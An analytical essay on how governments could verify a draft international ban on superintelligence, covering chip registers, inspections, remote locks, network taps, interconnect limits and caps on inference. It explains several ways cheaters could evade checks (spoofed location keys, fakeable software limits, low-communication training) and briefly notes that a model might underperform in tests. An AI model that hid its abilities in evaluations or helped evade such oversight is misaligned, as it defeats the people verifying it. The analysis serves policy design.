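The rule was probably not the only cause. A week before it, Downing (2026) had already reported a black-market price of $2.8 million in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Nvidia was restricting such rentals itself at the time. But a wider gap between legal and illegal prices makes smuggling more profitable, whatever caused the gap.

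A ban on superintelligence could make that gap much wider. Legal demand would fall because companies could no longer train large models, although they would still want chips to run existing ones. Anyone planning a secret project would pay more, particularly if governments also limited new production. Owners would have reason to sell before the deadline, and some might split their clusters into groups of 16 or fewer chips. MIRI's draft forbids splitting clusters this way, but officials would struggle to prove it if they did not know how many chips an owner had before.

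Owners who expect the ban to end within two or three years may hide chips in the hope of using or selling them legally afterwards. A permanent ban would make hoarding less attractive to ordinary companies, because the only future buyers would be criminals and defectors.

All this is a good reason to freeze transfers first. Governments would forbid moving AI chips out of their current buildings on the day they announce the ban. Owners would then declare their chips, and officials could allow moves again after counting them. MIRI's draft also restricts transfers, but only once the agreement takes effect, and owners would probably hear about it months earlier. National governments would have to impose the freeze themselves while negotiations continued.

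The United States could achieve a lot on its own because it has about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. It has already shown that it can impose a chip rule with little warning, as the November rule took effect the day it was announced. But a freeze could not include the 90-day grace period that rule had, because it would give owners time to do what the freeze was meant to prevent.

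A total freeze would also strand new chips on their way to data centers. If installation takes three months, about 4 million H100-equivalents were in transit or awaiting installation at the end of 2025. Governments could exempt deliveries to data centers that were already declared, as well as supervised repairs. They could also let companies sell chips as long as the hardware stayed in place, which would allow bankruptcies and loans to proceed normally.

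### Rules for loose chips

After the freeze, governments would need a lasting rule for small sales. The commentary on MIRI's draft calls only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, in case someone builds a larger cluster from "loose" chips outside inspected facilities.

Scher and colleagues considered requiring owners to register all such chips and every sale, but decided against it. They don't expect many loose chips to remain unaccounted for after governments list the larger clusters, and they think whistleblowers would help expose new ones. The commentary on the forerunner treaty, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the same rule and reasons.

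The draft is not consistent on this point. One paragraph of Article V requires notice and approval for "any planned transfer of AI chips", and under Article VI the Coalition Technical Body tracks sales within and between member states. Taken literally, these provisions already cover the sale of a single used H100. The commentary's version covers too little, because someone could buy 17 H100s one at a time without making any purchase above one H100-equivalent.

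Registering every data-center chip sale seems the better rule. Suppose small owners lawfully hold 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents, in groups of 16. A defector who wanted 10,000 would have to buy out at least 625 of these owners. Local officials making reasonable efforts might see nothing unusual in any one sale, but a central register could show that the same buyer, or a group of connected companies, had made hundreds of these purchases. Officials could also punish an unregistered sale without proving that the buyer was assembling a cluster.

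Registration would add a modest cost to chips that sell for thousands of dollars each, and gamers would not have to register their graphics cards. Governments have reason to keep the legal trade open, because marketplaces such as Compute Exchange and Stoa could report sales automatically, while a ban on resale would push more owners to private brokers, whose deals are harder to see. Determined smugglers would ignore the register either way, so governments would still need police work and might have to pay people to reveal hidden chips.

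The stricter rule matters more the longer a ban lasts. During a halt of two or three years, most chips might change hands once or not at all. Over decades, owners would resell replacement chips many times, and without a record of each sale the register would become as incomplete as the vendors' records are now.

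## Moving chips into inspected facilities

A register lists where chips were on the day their owners declared them. Inspectors need regular access to the buildings to check that the chips are still there. Article V of MIRI's draft therefore requires each state to keep every covered cluster in a declared facility that foreign inspectors can enter.

Scher and colleagues call this consolidation, although most chips would not move. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where it is if its operator can install monitoring equipment and adequate physical security. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into larger facilities, but they would still own them and could use them over the internet for permitted work, as cloud customers use rented chips.

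The draft's appendix has no rule for clusters between those sizes. A site with 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents uses roughly 1 to 10 megawatts, so moving it would be a large project. Inspecting it in place seems better unless the building is impossible to secure.

### Supervising the moves

Chips are easier to steal or swap in transit than in a guarded building, so the draft requires 14 days' notice and approval for each transfer. When chips cross a border, the sending and receiving states must also agree with the Coalition Technical Body on the route, who has custody, and how the receiver confirms delivery. If safety or security requires an immediate move, the state can report it afterwards, and the technical body checks the report.

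The technical body can also require chain-of-custody records, which list everyone who held the chips on the way. If a crate of 64 chips arrives with only 60, the records narrow the search to the people who handled it. The records are weaker evidence when a government controls the whole journey, because it could swap the chips for broken ones with copied serial numbers. To detect this, inspectors would have to switch on a sample of the chips at the destination.

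The number of shipments could also be a problem. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post on Plan A, about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers. If the other 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is in clusters that average 50 each, owners would have to make 4,000 shipments. After the notice period, 106 of the draft's 120 days would remain, so about 38 shipments would have to leave every day. Under the appendix, foreign inspectors would accompany only the major ones.

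### How many sites, and how far from an airport

The draft sets no maximum number of sites, but it prohibits a state from spreading its chips over so many that inspectors can't monitor them all. The technical body can order further consolidation, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so either could block an order to close some of its own sites.

The number of sites determines how many inspectors the agreement needs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, which would require 670 to 2,650 inspectors at two per site. Having someone on duty at all hours takes about five people per site, or roughly 1,700 to 6,600 in total. Governments could recruit that many, but not enough to cover tens of thousands of small sites.

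The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. At half of peak speed, the smallest cluster that could reach the Strict Threshold in that time is:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (10^15 FLOP per second × 43,200 seconds) = about 23,000 H100-equivalents

A larger site could finish a forbidden run before inspectors who had already landed could reach it. The travel rule is therefore useful at small and medium sites, but the largest ones need inspectors or tamper-proof cameras permanently on site. Article VII of the draft provides for both.

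### Power, floor space and time

Scher and colleagues warn that moving the chips could take longer than finding them, because the receiving facilities may need more capacity.

If small clusters contain 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of the stock, and each H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt including cooling, the receiving sites must supply roughly 200 megawatts more power. That is about a sixth of the power of the computing equipment in Colossus 2. If small clusters held 5 percent of the stock, the figure would be roughly 1,000 megawatts. Older chips would raise both figures because they use more electricity for the same amount of computing.

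The ban itself could free some of this power. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research and training. Switching off a quarter of those would free about 210 megawatts. But the idle racks would still take up floor space, and their owners might prefer to use them to serve customers. Halls designed for the newest liquid-cooled racks may also need changes before they can hold older air-cooled servers.

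Time is a tighter limit than power. CoreWeave has taken from a few weeks to about three months to install new hardware, even in buildings prepared for it. If officials found a cluster on day 100, as the appendix's timetable allows, and its owner gave notice that day, the chips could leave on day 114. Six of the draft's 120 days would remain to transport and reinstall them.

Sealing the chips before moving them would solve much of this. Owners could switch off small clusters and inspectors could seal them in place, treating the room as a declared facility until space became available elsewhere. Universities and small companies would lose the use of their hardware for some months, but the chips would be under control from the start. Governments could also spread the moves over a year or more to give inspectors time to watch each one.

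### Mixed buildings and secret sites

Many data centers contain both AI chips and ordinary servers. The draft asks states to avoid mixing the two where they can, because inspectors may have to judge what chips are doing from a building's electricity use, heat and network traffic. If ordinary servers use half of the electricity, a change in the total reveals less about the AI chips. Inspectors in a mixed building may also see the data of customers who have nothing to do with AI.

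Scher and colleagues acknowledge that separating the hardware might be more trouble than monitoring a mixed building. It would be cheaper to put the AI chips in their own rooms or locked cages, with separate electricity meters and network connections. A cloud company could then leave its ordinary servers in place.

Military and intelligence sites are harder to inspect. The rules for covered clusters apply even to the supercomputers that governments use to simulate nuclear weapons. At sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites could look unfair and weaken the agreement.

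A more serious weakness is the procedure for suspected violations. The draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and allows up to 20 of these challenge inspections per country each year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own military base. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the draft, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote against it. An agreement that relied on inspections to reassure two rivals would need a similar rule.

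### What arms control offers as precedent

Most of the draft's inspection rules have precedents. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and diagrams of the sites where they kept their declared weapons. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years. The treaty also banned keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, for much the same reason the draft discourages mixed data centers.

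The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories around the clock. They could weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civilian nuclear material at about 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

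AI chips are much smaller and more numerous than missiles. A gate inspector could hardly overlook a missile, but a person can carry an H100 out in a backpack. START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, while the world has 20 million H100-equivalents. If these were all H100s in eight-chip servers, putting one seal on each server would take 2.5 million seals, over a hundred times as many as the IAEA has in place.

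Unlike nuclear warheads, chips don't emit radiation that would reveal them if someone stole them. But one missing chip matters far less than one missing warhead, so inspectors could tolerate small errors in the count.

The largest difference is how quickly misuse can begin. A state that diverts uranium usually still has to enrich it and build a weapon. A data center's operator can start a forbidden training run without moving a single chip, and the resulting model is a file that can be copied elsewhere. Inspectors therefore have to do more than count chips, whereas a correct count of missiles gives them most of what they need to verify a missile treaty.

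The supply chain for chips is easier to control than the one for nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the goods that nuclear exporters restrict each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This would help inspectors keep track of replacement chips over several years.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle because the US already makes private companies accept inspection. American meat plants cannot slaughter animals without a government inspector on site, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. But data-center operators would be admitting foreign officials to buildings full of trade secrets, so the draft limits what inspectors may take away.

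### If a government seizes the chips

Consolidating chips in inspected facilities makes them easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. It also makes them easier for the host government to take over, because it could expel the inspectors. If the chips were still scattered, a government that wanted to break the ban would have to collect small clusters from hundreds of owners.

This objection is weaker for the United States and China, because most of their chips are already in large data centers that their governments could seize even without an agreement. About 2 million H100-equivalents are in China. If 1 percent of those are in small clusters, consolidation would add only 20,000 to the number the Chinese government could quickly seize. Consolidation would make more difference in a country with no large data centers, where a single national facility might hold every university's chips.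 Such a country could instead move its clusters to sites abroad and use them remotely.

Inspections would also expose the breach if a host country seized the chips, because other governments would learn of it when the inspectors had to leave or the cameras stopped working. How long they had to respond would depend on how many chips the host held. They might never find out if chips were secretly diverted from unmonitored sites.

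The draft relies on deterrence to prevent a seizure. Scher and colleagues argue that a government is less likely to break the agreement if others can credibly disable its chips, and that chips in known facilities are easier to disable. Article XII authorizes proportionate "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hacking and, as a last resort, military strikes.

The rule that a departing state must first surrender or disable its clusters could work for a small country under pressure from both leading powers, but it is much less credible for the powers themselves. The United States would have to surrender or disable about 14 million H100-equivalents just when it had decided that the agreement threatened its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues recognize the problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions. Bombing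 data centers in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that leaders would consider far worse than the violation, unless they were convinced that the alternative was extinction.

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger measures that they left out of the treaty text:

- **Mutual kill switches** would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's clusters.
- **Shared licensing** would make new chips stop working unless several countries kept renewing their approval.
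- **Hosting in third countries** would put important clusters where other parties could confiscate or destroy them if the owner's government withdrew.

Hosting is the only one of the three options that works with existing technology, but it gives the host country the same opportunity to seize the chips. It would help most if the hosts were small states that depended on both the United States and China and had few AI researchers of their own. Moving the chips would also be a huge undertaking, since the new sites would need as much electricity as the old ones. For the United States and China, a reliable kill switch would be better than anything in the treaty text, if engineers could build one that both sides trusted.

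### Checking and locking chips from a distance

If chips could reliably report their location or enforce a license, owners might not have to move them at all.

Location checks use a secret cryptographic key stored in the chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and returns it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so the time of the reply gives an upper limit on the distance:

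maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed up the signal, so a chip in Beijing cannot appear to be near a server in Singapore. But if someone extracts the key that identifies the chip, another computer near the server can reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart note that H100s have such a key, but that it is uncertain whether the key is secure against a capable government.

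Even a perfect location check based on response times would not replace consolidation. It can show which country a chip is in, which is enough for export controls, but not which building. Two thousand chips in one warehouse could give nearly the same response times as two thousand in separate offices across the same city.

Locks would be more useful for a ban because they work wherever the chip is. An international regulator could issue licenses that expire after a fixed time, and a chip would stop working when its license ran out. The period would have to be short, because 100,000 seized H100s with a month left on their licenses could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly half of what Grok 4's training required.

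Engineers might be able to add such controls to existing chips. One design encloses the chip and a small secure processor in a tamper-proof case, and the chip destroys itself if anyone opens the case. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the design would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Technicians need physical access to each chip to fit the case, so governments would still have to find the chips first. Each side would also need to make sure the other had not built a secret way around the controls.

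Scher and colleagues use a 2024 CNAS report's estimate, by Aarne and colleagues, that mechanisms robust enough to resist a government that cheats in secret would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might be ready within months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report, so they counted the two to five years from late 2025, when they were writing. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips would add one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Replacing the existing chips with new ones might take four years.

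Retrofitting would therefore finish between about late 2028 and late 2032. A three-year halt might end before remote controls were ready, so it would have to rely on inspectors throughout. During a decades-long halt or a permanent ban, manufacturers could build locks into every replacement chip, and governments might eventually let small owners keep their hardware at home. The old chips would still need inspection until they wore out.

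Belfield proposes a similar progression for a less restrictive agreement. Countries would begin with unique identifiers and a chip registry, then add custody records and random audits, and later introduce on-chip controls. Only countries that accepted oversight of their AI industries could import the most advanced chips. This condition would give countries a reason to join but would have little effect on chips they already owned.

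### Laws and tracking software in late 2026

In late 2026, the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would make companies verify where exported AI chips are through inspections, company statements or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

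The text that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Periodic audits of the buyer's site would satisfy it. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a buyer who knows when auditors are coming can move chips out beforehand. Random visits would fix this, and inspectors enforcing a ban would need them too.

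The requirement covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad. It would not affect the roughly 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity that is in the United States, and it apparently would not cover chips already abroad unless someone moved them.

In November the act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export-control bills, and Congress was expected to release the text within days.

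Nvidia already offers software that could help cooperative owners. Its Fleet Intelligence service became generally available for the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations in May 2026, free of charge (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026). The customer installs a program that inventories the chips and sends data to Nvidia, which can confirm cryptographically that the hardware and its software are genuine. According to a pre-launch Reuters report relayed by TechInformed, the program would estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to Nvidia's servers.

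The service is optional, and Nvidia has said it is not a kill switch, as Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the service could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The service does not cover the A100 or other makers' chips, including the TPUs that make up about a fifth of the world's stock. Inspectors could use its inventories to speed up a count at a declared data center, but China would be unlikely to accept an American company's data as proof that the United States was obeying a ban.

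## What the chips would be allowed to do

The same chips can run a chatbot or train its successor, so an inspector can't tell how a data center is being used just by counting its chips. Article VII of MIRI's draft therefore requires operators to accept continuous on-site checks of how they use their declared clusters. It leaves the methods to the Coalition Technical Body but lists candidates, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely.

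### The permitted uses

Under the draft, people could keep using existing versions of services such as ChatGPT. Inspectors would have to check that the chips are running a finished model rather than changing its weights, and that the agreement allows that model. If some permitted models can do dangerous work, inspectors would also have to find out what people use them for, which is much harder.

Weather simulation and much other scientific computing involve no AI but can run on the same chips. Inspectors would have to confirm that these chips were really running simulations. Article VII suggests restricting the precision of the numbers that the chips can process. Developers mostly train AI with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many simulations need 64-bit numbers, which AI chips handle far more slowly. A supercomputer limited to 64-bit arithmetic could still forecast the weather but would be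 poor at training AI. This restriction is becoming less useful as scientists adopt AI, since a forecast from a neural network looks like any other AI workload.

The draft also encourages narrow AI, meaning systems built for one application, such as drug discovery or a specific robotic task. The technical body can grant exemptions that let such projects train above the Strict Threshold under supervision, or that give them a presumption of approval below it. The Director-General decides which activities are safe, subject to the Executive Council's veto. To verify that a project stays narrow, inspectors would have to examine its code and data and test the finished model. A model trained only on X-ray images cannot write software, but a medical assistant built by further training a general language model would probably keep most of its general abilities.

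Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, but inspectors at a declared facility would have to verify that runs stay below this limit. A thousand H100s would reach it in under three hours, and an operator could continue a finished run by starting another from its saved weights. Inspectors would therefore need to add up the computation from all the runs used to train each model.

Between the two thresholds, developers may use only AI techniques on an approved list. They must also provide intermediate versions of the model on request, and the technical body can pause a run that produces worrying abilities. Scher and colleagues note that an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

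### When inspectors cannot tell

If the technical body decides that the available methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" about a cluster, the operator must switch it off. Inspectors or approved devices then check that it stays off. This is the easiest condition to verify, because a rack without power gives off no heat and sends no data. Unlike destroying the chips, switching them off means they can be used again once better methods exist.

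Because uncertainty leads to a shutdown by default, operators have a reason to make their machines easy to inspect. But the draft doesn't define "sufficient assurance", and rival governments could disagree about what counts.

Taken literally, the rule might switch off most of the world's AI chips on the first day. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately use pessimistic assumptions, such as that militaries use AI for secret work and that training across distant sites is almost as efficient as training in one place.

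Under milder assumptions, resident inspectors and simple physical restrictions could keep some commercial data centers open from the start.

### How inspectors could tell inference from training

Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it on separate groups of chips and combining the copies' changes to the weights after every step. Copies that serve users don't need to communicate with one another, because one user's answer doesn't depend on another's. Many proposals for checking how chips are used rely on this difference.

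*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes a complete verification system for two rival governments that don't trust each other's chips. Cankaya asks specialists to find mistakes in the draft. Most of the system's parts exist in some form, but nobody has built the whole system.

Checking starts with the operator declaring which model each group of chips is running, with what software and for what kind of work. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent under the START I arms control treaty by giving each other almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. An operator could easily write a false declaration, so inspectors need independent evidence to compare it with.

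Devices called network taps would collect that evidence. A tap copies the data entering and leaving a group of up to a few hundred chips. The data include customers' conversations and company secrets, so the tap sends inspectors only a hash, a short code that is calculated from the data but doesn't reveal their content. The operator keeps the original data or a way to reproduce them. If someone later alters the data, they will no longer match the hash.

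Inspectors then pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator supplies the matching data to a sealed set of computers in the same building. These computers run the declared model again on the same input and check that it produces the recorded output. Cankaya proposes at least three independent machines, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The machines would release a verdict only if they agreed. They might fit in three server racks.

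The comparison has to be exact, but chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order they add them in. Cankaya's method reproduces results to the last bit if the operator records details such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya demonstrated it on a model with about four billion weights, which is small by current standards.

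The sample can also be small, as it can when inspectors count chips. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,000 random checks would probably find at least one, whether the data center handled a million requests or a billion. But a mismatch may be only a malfunction, and a government that treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, and Cankaya does not specify that procedure.

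Re-running declared work does not rule out undeclared work on the same chips. Anyone training a model in secret has to store its unfinished weights somewhere, so inspectors could periodically wipe the memory by filling it with random data. They would then request random pieces of that data, allowing too little time for the operator to fetch them from elsewhere. If every piece arrives on time, the memory has no room for anything else. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and wiping its solid-state drives would take hours. A half-hour wipe every day would take up about 2 percent of the chips' working time. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun early-stage experiments.

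Power meters provide a check on the total amount of work. A thousand H100s running at full power use about 700 kilowatts. If inspectors calculate that the declared work needed only 500, the operator has to explain the other 200. The difference could be innocent, because power use varies with the software and the workload. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists predicting a workload's power use among the problems researchers still have to solve.

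Measurements can also help identify the type of work. Cankaya describes an experiment in which Hausenloy and Li gave data on chips' power, temperature and memory use to a Claude model, which classified the work as training or inference. Such a classifier could pick out clusters for closer inspection, but its results would be weak evidence for accusing a government of cheating.

Baker and colleagues recommend using several methods at once, so that a cheater who defeats one may still be caught by another. They describe six layers:

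- security features built into chips
- network taps
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Governments could start soonest with the layers that rely on people. It will probably remain possible to evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's thresholds require finer checks, because 1,000 H100s can exceed the Strict Threshold in 12 days.

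### Limiting the links between chips

Governments could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Article VII allows this. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project supervised by Scher, tested the method on two connected servers with two A100s each.

Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text requests took about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation produced the most inference traffic, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would therefore have allowed inference but kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so inspectors would need a separate procedure for that, such as checking the model on a trusted server first.

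The gap is larger for large models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. If each weight's update takes two bytes, a copy of the model has to send and receive this much at every step:

671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.34 terabytes

With a step every 10 seconds, that is about 268 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. For inference, they assume that each chip produces up to 10,000 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of one and takes about two bytes. A group of 72 chips then needs:

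72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 megabytes per second

Training therefore needs almost 200,000 times as much communication as inference. But developers have found ways to reduce it. In one method, called DiLoCo, each copy of the model trains on its own for many steps before the copies combine their changes. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the servers exchange results every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

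The table applies the same idea to the DeepSeek-R1 example, with a limit of 2 megabytes per second in each direction. It assumes that chips stop computing while they exchange results. The third row assumes that a future method also makes each exchange a hundred times smaller.

| Activity | Traffic needed per second | Compared with inference | Time for a two-month training run under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
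| Training, exchange at every step | 268 GB | 190,000 times | 11,000 years |
| Training, exchange every 500 steps | 540 MB | 370 times | 22 years |
| Training, exchange every 500 steps, 100 times smaller | 5.4 MB | 4 times | under 5 months |
| Inference | 1.4 MB | – | – |

These are rough estimates, and a model of this size might learn less well with so little communication. But on the same hardware, the limit would go from making training impossible to only doubling the time it takes. This is a good reason for the draft to restrict research into distributed training.

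Reinforcement learning may be a more immediate problem. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference, so the communication gap is smaller. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether link limits would prevent reinforcement learning.

Link limits also don't prevent training within a single group of chips. A cabinet of 72 B200s has as much computing power as about 164 H100s, so it could pass the Strict Threshold in ten weeks without exchanging data with any other cabinet. Inspectors would have to combine link limits with memory wipes or re-running. They would also need a different approach for supercomputers, because many scientific simulations require chips to exchange data constantly.

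The tested version is software that an engineering team could install in a couple of person-weeks. But it runs on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivial to fake. Rival governments would need separate devices, or slow cables that inspectors could see and seal.

The draft also allows limits on the chips' arithmetic speed. These would slow training more than text generation, because chips generating text often wait for data from memory. But inspectors would need to trust the mechanism that enforced the limits, and no existing chip has one that is secure enough.

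### When running a model becomes dangerous

All these methods would be enough if training were the only dangerous use of the chips. Scher and colleagues tentatively assumed this was true for the models of August 2025. By November 2026, there was strong evidence that models were speeding up AI research at leading companies.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at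 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

OpenAI published its own measurements later that month in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without help, OpenAI's AI agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference systems.

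AI companies can now test new ideas on enormous clusters. Under a ban, a model could still propose a better training method, but nobody could lawfully test it at full scale. AI assistance would therefore probably speed up research less than it does now. It would still pose some risk, because experiments below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval and some of their results would carry over to larger models.

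AI systems that can do research would also undermine the draft's restrictions on human researchers. Scher and colleagues think governments can enforce these restrictions partly because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Governments can interview these people, monitor their employment and pay them to do other work.

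None of that would stop a model from doing the research. Suppose a capable model produces 1,000 tokens per second on each H100, a tenth of the rate in the DeepSeek-R1 example, and each copy working as a researcher needs 100 tokens per second. Five hundred H100s could then run 5,000 of these researchers. They might be much less capable than the people they replaced, but 500 chips would be a tiny part of one large data center.

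The effect would grow with the length of the ban. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of its historical pace, the computation needed for a given ability would still fall threefold in ten years. If AI researchers doubled the remaining pace, it would fall ninefold. After thirty years, the reductions would be 27-fold and 729-fold.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever better successors, less than a year away. This is far from certain, because METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. But METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, so any agreement negotiated now should limit inference from the start.

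### Ways to limit inference

Governments could allow the chips to run only models on an approved list. Inspectors can check compliance reliably by re-running samples, since a model either matches a listed one or doesn't. Cankaya would also list the software built around each model, because it can make a model more capable without changing its weights.

The harder decision is which models to approve. A list of every model that existed when the agreement began would include those that already help with AI research. Governments could instead exclude any model that does AI research better than the models of August 2025. Users would lose the most capable systems but keep many useful ones. Officials would need good tests, because a model might perform worse in a test than in use. The list wouldn't apply to clusters too small to need declaring.

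Monitoring how people use the models would preserve more of their value. AI companies already look for users who ask for help with biological weapons. Under Cankaya's design, an AI inspector in the sealed computers could read a sample of conversations and report only whether it found a violation. One proposed protocol allows only the answers true, false, unsure and error.

Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect would be using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Much AI research is ordinary programming and statistics, so an inspector would often see only a harmless-looking part of a project. If a monitoring system screened a million conversations a day and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, officials would have 1,000 false alarms a day to investigate. Users would also have to accept that a system approved by a foreign government might read their conversations.

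Governments could enforce a cap on total inference without reading prompts or outputs, but the cap would have to be extremely low to prevent AI research. The United States has about 14 million H100-equivalents. If it could use only 1 percent of them to run models, those 140,000 could still run 1.4 million AI researchers under the same assumptions. A cap low enough to prevent AI research would end almost every other use first. Caps make more sense for particular models. For example, governments could allow the most capable ones to run on a few hundred closely watched chips for medical research.

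The strictest option is to shut down general-purpose models and keep only scientific computing, narrow AI and systems such as those that choose posts on social media. Compliance would be easiest to check if operators moved the permitted systems to separate machines. The shutdown would end the services that Scher and colleagues most wanted to preserve.

An approved list with an ability limit seems the best of these options, because most daily checks would have a definite answer. Content monitoring could then focus on models just below the limit, where mistakes would matter most. Models above the limit would stay off unless governments agreed on a specific supervised use. If AI development continues for several more years before an agreement, even the models most people rely on might be above any safe limit, and the list would amount to a shutdown.

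### Whether permitted use is worth the cost

Permission to keep using AI chips is one of the draft's main incentives to join. Members could buy new chips and run them under supervision, while sales to nonmembers would face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues compare this to the nuclear system, in which countries without nuclear weapons can have civilian reactors if they accept inspections. By default, the draft still lets nonmembers rent chips in members' data centers, which would weaken the incentive, though the commentary suggests that members could forbid it.

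The United States and China don't need a treaty to get chips. For them, allowing some uses would mainly make an agreement easier to accept, because companies could keep earning money from hardware they had already bought. A ban that turned all of it off would face much stronger opposition.

The monitoring equipment should be affordable. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For a $30,000 H100, 10 percent is $3,000. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour, the chip would earn that back in about 46 days. If rents fell by three-quarters because nobody could train large models, it would take about six months.

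The larger drawback is the risk that someone misuses the chips without inspectors noticing. Every permitted use keeps chips powered, staffed and ready for forbidden work, which inspectors have to distinguish from a lot of legitimate activity. Scientific computing and weaker approved models seem worth this risk because their benefits are large and the checks are relatively simple. The case for allowing models that can do AI research is much weaker, because their misuse would be the most dangerous and the hardest to check for reliably.

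The length of the ban also affects the decision. Cankaya wants a system that operators could install within weeks or months, but the design still needs engineering work and testing by people trying to break it. If Harack and colleagues are right about the five years, a three-year halt would end before governments could verify most uses, so during the halt governments would have to leave many chips off or accept weaker evidence. A ban lasting decades would leave time to build better equipment and switch more chips back on, but inspectors would have to keep improving their methods as long as people or AIs kept finding ways to train models with less communication.

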